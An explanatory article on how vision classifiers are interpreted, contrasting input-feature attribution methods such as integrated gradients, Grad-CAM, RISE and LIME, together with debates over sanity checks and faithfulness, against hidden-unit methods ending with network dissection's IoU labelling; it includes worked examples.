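# Explaining vision networks by input features or by hidden units: network dissection and the debate around it

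## What are the two kinds of explanation?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as bedroom, kitchen or ski resort. For most of the 2010s, the standard classifier was the convolutional neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights using labelled examples. Because people don't write the rules by hand, they can't look up why the network classified a particular photograph as "bedroom".

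Researchers have tried two ways of explaining the score a vision network gives a photograph. One shows which regions of the photograph raised the score. The other identifies the parts of the network that became active and names what they respond to. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) draw this distinction in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, and Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* as the difference between asking "where" and asking "what".

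### From pixels to a score

Suppose the photograph shows a bedroom with a lamp on the nightstand, and the network is Places-CNN, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. It uses the design of AlexNet, an influential early network, and was trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Its top answer is right half the time. The training labels named the scene but not the objects in it.

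The photograph enters as a grid of 227 by 227 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer holds 96 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, in this layer 11 pixels on a side. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies every pixel value by the weight that covers it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the sum with the same weights, until it has covered the whole image. This sliding sum is a convolution. In symbols, the value at position p is

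a(p) = max(0, b + Σ w(c, d) · v(c, p + d)),

where v holds the pixel values, w the filter's weights and b the constant, and the sum runs over the colours c and over the offsets d inside the filter.

The filter fits in 55 positions across and 55 down, so it produces a grid of 3,025 numbers. That grid is an activation map, and the filter together with its map is a hidden unit. Many papers call a hidden unit a "neuron", "filter" or "channel". Because the network applies the same weights at every position, a lamp on the left of the picture and the same lamp on the right produce much the same high value, at different places in the grid. A researcher who wants a single number per image can sum the map or take its maximum, but this loses the location.

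Each filter in the second layer is applied to all 96 activation maps from the first layer at once, rather than to pixels. A second-layer unit can therefore respond to a combination of the simple edges and colours that first-layer units detect, and units in later layers can respond to combinations of those combinations. A pooling step between some layers shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

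Each value in a deep layer depends on a patch of the original photograph, its receptive field, whose size follows from the network's design. A first-layer value depends on a patch 11 pixels wide. Pooling takes the largest of three neighbouring values, spaced four pixels apart, which widens the patch to 11 + 4 + 4 = 19 pixels. By the last pooling step, the same arithmetic gives 195 pixels, most of the photograph. But a pixel inside the receptive field may have almost no influence, so Zhou, Khosla and colleagues also measured the field's effective size. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different spot in every copy with a small random patch. They recorded how much the activation changed each time and averaged the results.

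| Stage | Hidden units | Size of activation map | Receptive field by design (pixels per side) | Receptive field as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.8 |
| Second pooling | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37.4 |
| Third convolution | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52.1 |
| Fourth convolution | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.0 |
| Last pooling | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72.0 |

At the last pooling step, the measured patch has about a seventh of the area that the network's design allows. This is partly why it makes sense to ask whether a unit there responds to a lamp, even though the design would let it respond to most of the room.

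The next two layers, with 4,096 units each, combine values from all positions, so each unit outputs one number instead of a map. A final layer turns those numbers into 205 scores. For this photograph, "bedroom" scores highest.

### Two answers for the same bedroom

An explanation by input features identifies the pixels, patches or regions of the image that the score depended on. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues took photographs in which people had outlined every object and removed one object at a time, always the one whose loss lowered the score for the correct answer least, until the network gave a wrong answer. What remained just before that point was roughly the least the network needed. For bedrooms, this included the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Attribution methods go further and give every input feature a number for its contribution. These numbers are usually drawn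 over the photograph as a heat map, which in the example photograph might be bright over the bed and fainter over the lamp.

An explanation by hidden units starts from the activation maps. In the last pooling layer of Places-CNN, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found six units that each respond to a different type of lamp. *Places* (2016), which describes the photograph collection used to train the network, also mentions units for beds and chairs in that layer. In the example, the explanation would be that units that respond to beds were active in one part of the image, a unit that responds to table lamps was active in another, and rooms with beds and lamps tend to be bedrooms.

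The last step of that sentence is an assumption unless someone ties the units to the score. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) do this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* for a simple case. They reduce each of a network's final activation maps to one number x and train a classifier that adds up these numbers with weights:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Each product is one unit's share of the score s, and the explanation consists of the units with the largest shares and their labels. For a photograph that the classifier called "fishing", the top units were labeled person, tree, river and water. The classifier called a photograph of gardening "cutting vegetables", and a unit labeled "table" had responded to the ground. Zhou, Bau and colleagues treat this as the unit's mistake. But "table" may instead be too narrow a name for what the unit responds to, and one photograph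 may not be enough to tell which interpretation is right.

The two kinds of explanation can identify different objects. *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* (2024) uses ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge, to list the core concepts of a bedroom, which include lamp, bed and nightstand. Places-CNN has six lamp units, but Zhou, Khosla and colleagues report only bed, wall and window from their reduced bedroom images. These findings are compatible because their procedure discards whatever the network does not need, including objects that raise the score when present.

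### One image or all images

A heat map of the bedroom photograph explains the network's score for that photograph only. It is no less correct if the next bedroom gets a high score because of its curtains. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls such an explanation "local" and an explanation of the network as a whole "global". It classifies attribution as usually local, and a statement of what a hidden unit responds to as global.

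"This unit detects lamps" is a claim about every image the network might receive. It means that lamps activate the unit and that a lamp is present when the unit is strongly active. Any new photograph can count against either part. A unit explanation of a single prediction therefore combines a local fact with a generalisation. The activation map shows that the unit was active on this photograph, but the claim that this activity means "lamp" rests on other photographs, and any error in it carries over to the explanation.

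Attribution usually gives local explanations and the study of units usually gives global ones, but both have exceptions. Zhang and colleagues treat local and global as the ends of a scale, with explanations of groups of similar images in between. They also point out that a researcher can apply attribution to a hidden unit instead of the final score, to find which pixels made the unit respond to a particular photograph. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues did something similar when they covered small patches of images to measure receptive fields.

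### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" is used in both kinds of explanation, which obscures the difference between them. In work on attribution, a feature is part of the input; Zhang and colleagues write that for an animal classifier the "input features are all the pixels of the input image". In work on hidden units, a feature is something the network has learned. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on interpreting networks, uses the word for the edges, textures and objects that successive layers represent. The chapter also recommends combining "feature visualization", where the features are patterns inside the network, with "feature attribution", where they are pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues use "feature" in a third sense, for the activations of units.

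In a paper, "the features behind a prediction" could mean parts of the image, shown in a heat map, or a list of internal units. Calling a part of the image an "input feature" and a channel of an internal layer a "hidden unit" avoids this ambiguity.

### Looking at a unit

A hidden unit has a number, a block of weights and an activation map for every image, but no label describing what it responds to. Before automatic labelling, researchers had two ways of finding this out.

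One way to explain a hidden unit was to search a large collection for its maximally activating images, the ones it responds to most strongly. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues ran 200,000 photographs through the network and, for each unit, cut the top images down to the region that had activated it. They showed 60 of these cut-outs to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers wrote down the common theme, marked the cut-outs that didn't fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups, from simple colours up to whole scenes. A unit's precision was the share of its cut-outs that fitted the theme. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

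Objects in real photographs often occur together, which makes it hard to tell what a unit responds to. In an example from *Learned Features*, a unit's top images all show a dog with a tennis ball, so the viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or both. Lamps and nightstands pose the same problem. Cutting out the active region helps only to the extent that the region excludes the neighbouring object. Even when cropped, the top images show only what is present when the unit responds most strongly, so they leave out the lamps that fail to activate it.

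The alternative is to have a computer make the image. The network's weights stay fixed, and an optimisation procedure searches for the picture that maximises the unit's total activation:

best image = arg max Σ a(image, p), summed over all positions p.

The search usually begins with random noise. At each step, the procedure calculates how changing each pixel would affect the activation and adjusts the pixels accordingly. The result is a synthetic preferred image, which most papers call a feature visualization. Because the image doesn't come from a camera, a tennis ball should appear in it only if it raises the activation. But an unconstrained search tends to produce noise, so researchers restrict it. They may shift, rotate or rescale the image between steps, penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or allow only images that a second network trained to generate pictures can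 produce.

*Places* used such a generating network on units in the last pooling layer of a scene classifier, and found the synthetic images very similar to the regions that activated the same units in photographs. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some reason to believe both. The support is weaker than it looks, though, because a generator trained to make natural-looking pictures will tend to produce natural-looking objects whatever the unit responds to.

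Both techniques require a person to look at pictures. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) objected that visualizations reduce a network's workings to images that someone must then interpret. A single network can also have thousands of units to look at. *Learned Features* counts more than 5,000 in the convolutional layers of Inception V1. Bau, Zhou and colleagues responded with a method that automatically scores each unit against labelled concepts.

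### What the dispute is about

Arguments over which kind of explanation is better often run together three questions that need different evidence.

Both kinds of explanation can be wrong about the network. A heat map that is bright over the bed is wrong if the bed had no influence on the score, and labeling a unit "lamp" is wrong if the unit responds just as strongly to vases.

A heat map describes only influence on the output, so asking whether it is accurate is nearly the same as asking whether it accounts for the output. A unit label can be accurate without accounting for the output. For example, a unit may respond only to lamps while the score for "bedroom" hardly depends on it. To test whether the score depends on the unit, researchers have to change the unit's activation and measure the effect on the score.

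Zhou, Sun and colleagues require a good explanation to be both faithful to the network and simple enough for a person to understand. An explanation can meet one requirement without the other. A heat map that correctly highlights the lamp doesn't show whether its shape, its brightness or its place beside the bed mattered, and even an accurate list of 40 active units may be too long for anyone to take in. Finding out whether either explanation helps people predict the network's next mistake requires experiments with people.

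## What does an explanation in input features show, and where does it fail?

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) divides recent attribution methods into two broad families, those that calculate derivatives of the score and those that alter the image and run the network again. Grad-CAM belongs to the first family, but it takes derivatives with respect to activation maps instead of pixels.

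### Gradients

The gradient of a score at a pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. Calculating it for every pixel takes little computation, because it needs only a single backward pass through the network. But the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes.

A network with one input computes f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate a requirement they call sensitivity, which says that if two inputs differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution.

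Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of anything to recognise. For photographs they use a black image. The method follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the image x, calculates the gradient along the way and adds up the results:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

F is the score, i indexes the input features, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which is usually within 5% of the exact value.

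A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y₂ = x₂, F = 2y₁ + y₂.

For the input (1, 1), both y₁ and y₂ equal 1, so F = 3. For the baseline (0, 0), F = 0. On the line between them, x₁ and x₂ both equal α, so y₁ = ReLU(2α − 1), which stays at zero until α reaches one half. Over the first half of the line, the gradient of F is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Over the second half, it is 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. Each input moves by 1, so its attribution equals its average gradient, which is 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

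The attributions from integrated gradients add up to 3, the difference between F at the input and F at the baseline. They always add up to this difference, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The plain gradient lacks this property. At (1, 1) it gives 2 and 3, which add up to 5.

Integrating gradients along any path from the baseline to the image also gives a complete attribution, but the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Averaging over several paths gives other complete methods, including the Shapley value, which comes from economics, where it is used to share a joint cost. The widely used method SHAP is based on it. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ sets the minimum, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede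 that preferring one answer to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

The choice of baseline also affects the heat map. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black pixel always gets zero when the baseline is black. If the lamp in the bedroom photograph has a black base, the base will not show up in the heat map, even if the score depends heavily on it.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM starts from the activation maps of the last convolutional layer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, set out its two steps. The method first gives each hidden unit k a weight, the average gradient of the class score S over all positions p in that unit's activation map Aₖ:

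wₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p),

where Z is the number of positions. It then multiplies every map by its weight, adds the maps together position by position and replaces negative totals with zero:

heat map(p) = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ(p)).

A unit gets a large positive weight if more activation in it would raise the score for "bedroom". The heat map is bright wherever such units are active. The map has the same resolution as the layer, so software enlarges it to fit the photograph. In Places-CNN, each cell of that layer's grid covers a square about 17 pixels wide, so the map can show where the nightstand is but can't trace the outline of the lamp.

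Grad-CAM uses hidden units to compute its heatmap but doesn't show which ones contributed. It adds their maps together, so the heatmap looks the same whether a bright cell over the nightstand comes from a lamp unit, a furniture unit or several weak contributions.

### Hiding parts of the image

Perturbation methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, so they work without access to its weights. RISE covers the image with random masks, often thousands, and records the network's score for each masked copy. A pixel's attribution is the average score over the copies in which that pixel was visible. LIME divides the image into patches of similar colour, hides random sets of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which patches were visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's attribution is its coefficient in the linear model.

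If hiding an input means setting it to zero, there are only four possible copies for the small network. F is 0 when both inputs are hidden, 0 when only x₁ is visible, 1 when only x₂ is visible and 3 when both are visible. The table compares the results of different methods on the same network at the same input.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 2 | 3 |
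| Hide one input, record the drop in F | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| RISE, over all four copies | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| LIME, with all four copies weighted equally | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All the methods rank x₂ first. The amounts are calculated correctly but differ because the methods measure different things. LIME's linear model also gets the score wrong by 0.5 on each of the four copies, because no linear model can reproduce a network in which x₁ matters only when x₂ is present.

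Sundararajan and colleagues have two objections to LIME. The altered copies may all fall in a region where the score doesn't change, so an important input gets no credit. Images also have so many pixels that testing enough altered copies of one photograph takes a great many runs of the network.

### The case for explaining by input features

Attribution explains a particular decision by the network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. In their example, the attributions fell on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions. They were negative inside the lesions and positive around the rims, which suggested that the network relied on the boundaries. A specialist deciding a borderline case wants to know why the network gave this eye its grade more than what a hidden unit responds to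 across thousands of other eyes.

The method also needs no list of concepts. A unit label has to come from such a list, whereas a heat map can highlight a texture or camera artefact that nobody thought to name. Sundararajan and colleagues used attributions to find a design fault in a network for predicting how molecules behave, without having to suspect the fault in advance. Atoms with different neighbours were getting identical attributions because the network didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

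Finally, input-feature methods produce a separate map for each answer. A reader can compare the maps for "bedroom" and "hotel room" on the same photograph at a glance, which is easier than comparing two lists of units. If the method is complete, the map's values also sum to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, so the reader can calculate what share of that difference a region accounts for.

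### Where, but not what

In the paper that introduced integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues write that they have not addressed interactions between input features "or the logic employed by the network". Their attributions cannot distinguish the small network F from the simpler function G = x₁ + 2x₂ at (1, 1), where both equal 3 and both have attributions of 1 and 2. But in G, x₁ contributes 1 whatever x₂ is, while in F it contributes nothing unless x₂ is also present. Similarly, a network that adds a little to "bedroom" for any lamp could produce the same heat map for the photograph as one that does so only for a lamp beside a bed.

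Some recent methods look for the interactions directly. *H-Sets* (2026) searches for sets of input features that jointly affect the score and assigns each set an attribution. This could distinguish F from G. But the method still yields only regions, so a reader has to decide what about the lamp and the bed affected the score.

Readers can also wrongly assume that a bright region of a heat map contains evidence for the answer. Suppose glare from a camera flash brightens a whole retina photograph, and the network corrects for it by subtracting the brightness of an empty corner. The heat map correctly highlights the corner, because changing it would change the score, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that the corner shows disease.

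A heat map can still be a starting point for experiments. Once it has highlighted the lamp, one can recolour the lamp, blur it or move it across the room and see how the score changes. These tests turn an attribution into an explanation of what the network uses. But a person has to think of what to test, and nothing in the map indicates that the network might be responding to the warm colour of the light.

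### Maps that survive the loss of the network

Adebayo and colleagues went further than the objections so far and questioned whether the heat map even marks the right parts of the image. They used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Starting at the output, they worked back through 17 blocks of layers, replacing the learned weights with random numbers until none remained, and redrew the heat map at each stage. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change a great deal.

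Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same picture even as the network's weights were randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that picture by Grad-CAM's. The pictures from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, and Adebayo and colleagues judged that these two methods passed the test. The result for integrated gradients was less clear. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke up almost immediately.

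In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks were more than 95% accurate on the training images but no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes of brightness without using a trained network. Its output closely resembles some heat maps. They explain the resemblance using a one-layer convolutional network with random weights, where the gradient is the same throughout uniform areas and changes at edges. Even without this effect, methods that multiply by the input copy the photograph's outlines into the map. A viewer may therefore be reassured by an outline of the bird that comes from the photograph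 itself.

Several later papers dispute how much this test can establish. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that two of the inventors of integrated gradients replied in 2018 that their method passes if the comparison distinguishes positive from negative values. The original data already suggested this, so the reply mostly corrects the verdict on one method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights.

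Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the checks. Most ImageNet photographs show one centred object. An untrained network may already respond most to that object, and the correct map for the trained network also highlights it, so the two maps can match even if the method works perfectly. They therefore built tasks in which the correct map for the trained network was known and differed from the map for an untrained one. In one task, they placed photographs from two groups of objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting both objects for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one.

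This shows that guided backpropagation doesn't ignore the network altogether. But on ordinary photographs, its picture still doesn't let us tell a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that a carefully designed version of the test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad.

Binder and colleagues criticise how randomisation tests score attribution maps. Guided backpropagation does badly when the weights are random, yet it beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients when they blurred the regions with the highest attributions and measured how far the network's score fell. They give two reasons for the conflict. First, the usual similarity measure depends on how far two maps vary together, so maps full of random noise count as very different from each other and do very well on the test. Second, randomising the upper layers has less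 effect than one might expect, because areas that strongly activate the untouched lower layers tend to keep contributing strongly to the output. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, the scores before and after randomising a layer can remain closely correlated, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

Several of these researchers helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which also does poorly on the test, so they had a stake in the result. But the argument about noise is mathematical, so its validity doesn't depend on who made it. They recommend using the test only to establish whether a map depends on the weights, not to rank methods by their scores.

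Whether a method passes the randomisation test can depend on how similarity between maps is measured. Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed, but on structural similarity, one of their four measures, its maps scored about as high as those of the two methods that failed. Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the test. One version averages over many samples to reduce noise. Another replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random. The original test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, and found that the maps before and after randomisation were more alike on one correlation measure than on another.

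### What a correct sum can hide

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) examine what a person can infer from an attribution map, rather than whether the map is well made. They prove that, for some questions about a network's behaviour, attributions from any method that is both complete and linear can be no more useful than guessing. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of its attributions for each network. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

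One extra ReLU is enough to show how this can happen. Add a term to the small network that depends only on x₁:

H = F + 4x₁ − 8 × ReLU(x₁ − 0.5).

The added term is zero at x₁ = 0, rises to 2 halfway and returns to zero at x₁ = 1. H therefore equals 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, just as F does. By linearity, the integrated gradients attributions for H are those for F plus those for the added term. The added term doesn't depend on x₂, so its attribution to x₂ is zero. By completeness, its two attributions sum to zero, so its attribution to x₁ is also zero. The attributions for H are therefore 1 and 2, the same as for F.

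Darkening x₁ slightly, from 1 to 0.9, lowers F from 3 to 2.8 but raises H from 3 to 3.2. The attributions, 1 and 2, are the same for both networks, so nobody could tell from them which way the score will move.

The general result makes two assumptions. The question must concern how the network behaves close to the image, in a region that doesn't extend to the baseline. The class of possible networks must also be rich enough that either behaviour near the image can occur with the same attributions, because the function can vary elsewhere. Networks built from ReLUs easily meet this second condition. A person then uses some rule to decide from the attributions which of two behaviours the network has. The rule's worst-case rate of correct answers when the first behaviour holds, added to its worst-case rate when the second holds, can't exceed 100%, the total that tossing a coin achieves.

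The theorem covers only the worst case, so it leaves open how often a trained network bends like H somewhere between a black image and a photograph. If such bends were rare, attributions could be a good guide most of the time. But Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on three image data sets and found results close to guessing, so the problem isn't confined to networks built to cause it.

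The theorem also does not undermine completeness. The attributions for H correctly account for the change in score from 0 to 3 along the line from the baseline. The error comes from using them to predict the effect of a small edit. The plain gradient is not complete, but it predicts that effect better, since at (1, 1) its value for x₁ is 2 in F and −2 in H. Running the network on the darkened input also answers the question. The paper's practical advice is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then, where possible, query the network directly. For a photograph, the amount of computation depends on how many edits one wants to try, and a heat map may still help in choosing them.

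Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, three independent researchers, argue in their 2026 preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of input features can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are collinear, meaning that one can be calculated from another by a linear formula. They say the order of such a pair is a coin flip. The result may well matter for images, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. But they measured the size of the effect on four classes of model, and the result needs independent checking before anyone relies on it for vision networks.

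### Measuring faithfulness in 2025 and 2026

Newer work has added tests of faithfulness but has not settled on one. The most familiar are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed along with RISE. Deletion removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and the score should fall quickly. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred image, and the score should rise quickly. The area under the score curve should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

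*AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of a network that recognises plant diseases from photographs of leaves, shows how insertion and deletion tests can conflict. For 200 test images, it compared adding or removing pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, with doing so in random order. On insertion, the two methods scored 0.932 and 0.925, a little better than the 0.902 of random order. On deletion, where lower is better, they scored 0.356 and 0.340, clearly worse than random order at 0.225. The paper attributes this to the leaf filling most of the frame, so that removing one compact area leaves plenty of diseased texture elsewhere. That is plausible, but random removal also damages the texture everywhere at once and produces images unlike any in the network's training data.

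In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that when pixels are removed from an image, the network's score may drop because those pixels mattered or because the altered image is strange. They could find no experiment that separated the faults of the test, the network and the attribution method, so they turned to formal requirements such as completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the change in the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several "inequivalent ways", and one of them is to check for this same sum. Completeness can't replace a test of faithfulness, because complete methods pass that check automatically.

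A good result on one of the many available measures is weak evidence of good results on the others. For example, *H-Sets* reports that its method beats all its rivals on faithfulness correlation, which replaces random sets of input features with baseline values and checks whether the change in the score matches their attributions. This measure is reasonable, but it is close to what a method built around sets is designed to get right.

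Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, find a similar confusion in tests of whether heat maps stay stable when the image changes slightly. Such tests largely ignore whether the network's output also changed. If it did, an unstable map may accurately reflect an unstable network, in which case the test wrongly attributes the instability to the explanation method.

Another response is to make a narrower claim than "these pixels caused the answer", one that is easier to check. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) select a part of the image that is enough to preserve the network's answer whatever the rest contains. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique for controlling error rates, and the user sets how reliably the answer should be preserved. Across six data sets, selecting whole patches worked better than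 selecting single pixels. However, a region can be enough for an answer without being what the network used in the full photograph.

A masked image may get the same answer as the original while the network processes it differently inside, and a test based only on the output will still count the mask as faithful. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore compares the hidden-layer activations for the masked and original images, and checks whether evidence for the answer can appear even when the input is entirely black. A match in the hidden layers is stronger evidence than a match in the output alone, but it does not show what any of the active units respond to.

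## How does network dissection find out what a hidden unit detects?

Network dissection automates a job that people first did by hand, naming what each hidden unit detects. When Zhou, Khosla and colleagues paid workers to name the units of Places-CNN, they accepted any word or phrase, because a fixed list might have steered workers away from unexpected answers. They also added three images with strongly negative scores for the unit to each set of images, and workers had to mark those three as misfits before submitting an answer.

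### Object detectors that nobody trained

According to the workers' answers, 141 of the 256 units in the last pooling layer responded to objects, although the network had been trained only on scene labels. Fifteen responded to buildings and nine to people, with different units responding most strongly to people at different sizes or doing different things. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet, which has object labels, had fewer object units. Fifteen of its units responded to dogs, which fits ImageNet's many animal categories.

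To find out why some objects had units and others didn't, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used 8,220 photographs in which people had outlined every object. They tested whether the network had learned the most common objects or the ones that best tell scenes apart, as a bed tells a bedroom from a kitchen. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared, and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. Usefulness for the task therefore predicts the number of units better than frequency does. The researchers could not tell whether the other 115 units had failed to finish learning or represented textures and parts that the network uses alongside objects.

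For some of the named units, they also treated the region where the unit was strongly active as a guess at the object's outline and compared it with the true outline. They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the guess and the true outline divided by the area covered by either.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reversed this procedure. They calculated the overlap between every unit and every concept in a large vocabulary, then named each unit after the concept that matched best, so nobody had to look at the unit first. The instructions for their released code give a running time of about 40 minutes for one layer of AlexNet.

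### A vocabulary of labelled pixels

The vocabulary covers six kinds of concept and comes from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled from five existing image collections.

| Kind | Concepts | Example | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | airport terminal | 38 | The whole image |
| Object | 584 | lamp | 491 | An outlined region |
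| Part | 234 | wheel | 854 | An outlined region |
| Material | 32 | wood | 1,703 | An outlined region |
| Texture | 47 | striped | 140 | The whole image |
| Colour | 11 | red | 59,250 | Individual pixels |

People supplied all the labels except the colours. A program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names, based on earlier research on how people name colours.

The collections had different labels for the same things, so Bau, Zhou and colleagues merged synonyms and ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". They excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel with the label "left front cat leg" in one of the original collections has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

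The numbers in the table add up to 1,376 concepts, but an illustration in the same paper refers to 1,197 segmentation tasks, one for each concept. The longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeats the table and gives the total as 1,197. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, also gives 1,197 concepts, in 63,305 images. The code may explain the difference. One label can belong to several kinds, for example object and part, and the program assigns it to the kind in which it covers the most area. If such a label is counted once for each kind in the table but only once in the total, 179 repeats would account for the gap, though neither version of the paper confirms this.

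### From activation map to label

Dissection doesn't change the network's weights. A program runs every Broden image through the network and stores the activation maps of the chosen layer. For each unit k, it then finds the threshold Tₖ that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image:

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005.

Each unit has its own threshold, so units with generally large activations get no advantage over units with small ones. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, an activation map has 13 × 13 positions, so the 63,305 images give each unit about 10.7 million activations. Roughly 53,000 of them exceed the threshold, which is less than one per image on average. If a unit responds to lamps, most of those 53,000 should come from photographs that contain lamps.

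The activation map is much coarser than the labels, so the program enlarges it. It places each value at the centre of the receptive field it came from and fills the gaps by bilinear interpolation, which averages the four surrounding values and gives nearer ones more weight. It then sets every pixel that reaches Tₖ to 1 and every other pixel to 0. This produces a binary mask, Mₖ(x), which marks where unit k was strongly active in image x.

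L_c(x) is the corresponding mask for concept c, with a 1 wherever image x has that label. The score for the pair is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

where the vertical bars count pixels and both sums run over the images. The sums leave out any image that has no label of the same kind as c. If nobody labelled the textures in a photograph, for example, it provides no evidence about whether a unit responds to stripes.

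Bau, Zhou and colleagues call unit k a detector for concept c if the IoU exceeds 0.04. When a unit exceeds this threshold for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest score. They measure how interpretable a layer is by counting the different concepts that remain, which they call unique detectors, so six units that detect grass add only one to the count.

### A worked example

Suppose the data set contained only three small images, and the concept is "lamp".

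| Image | Pixels in the unit's mask | Pixels labelled "lamp" | Overlap | Union | IoU for this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 22 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 12 | 38 | |

Each union is the mask plus the label minus the overlap, which would otherwise count twice. Network dissection divides the total overlap by the total union, which gives 12/38, or about 0.32. Averaging the three separate scores would give about 0.23.

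The results differ because of the third image, where the unit was active but there was no lamp. This image counts for a third of the average, however small the mistake, but adds only four pixels to the union in the total. If it had no object labels at all, the program would leave it out and the score would rise to 12/34, or about 0.35.

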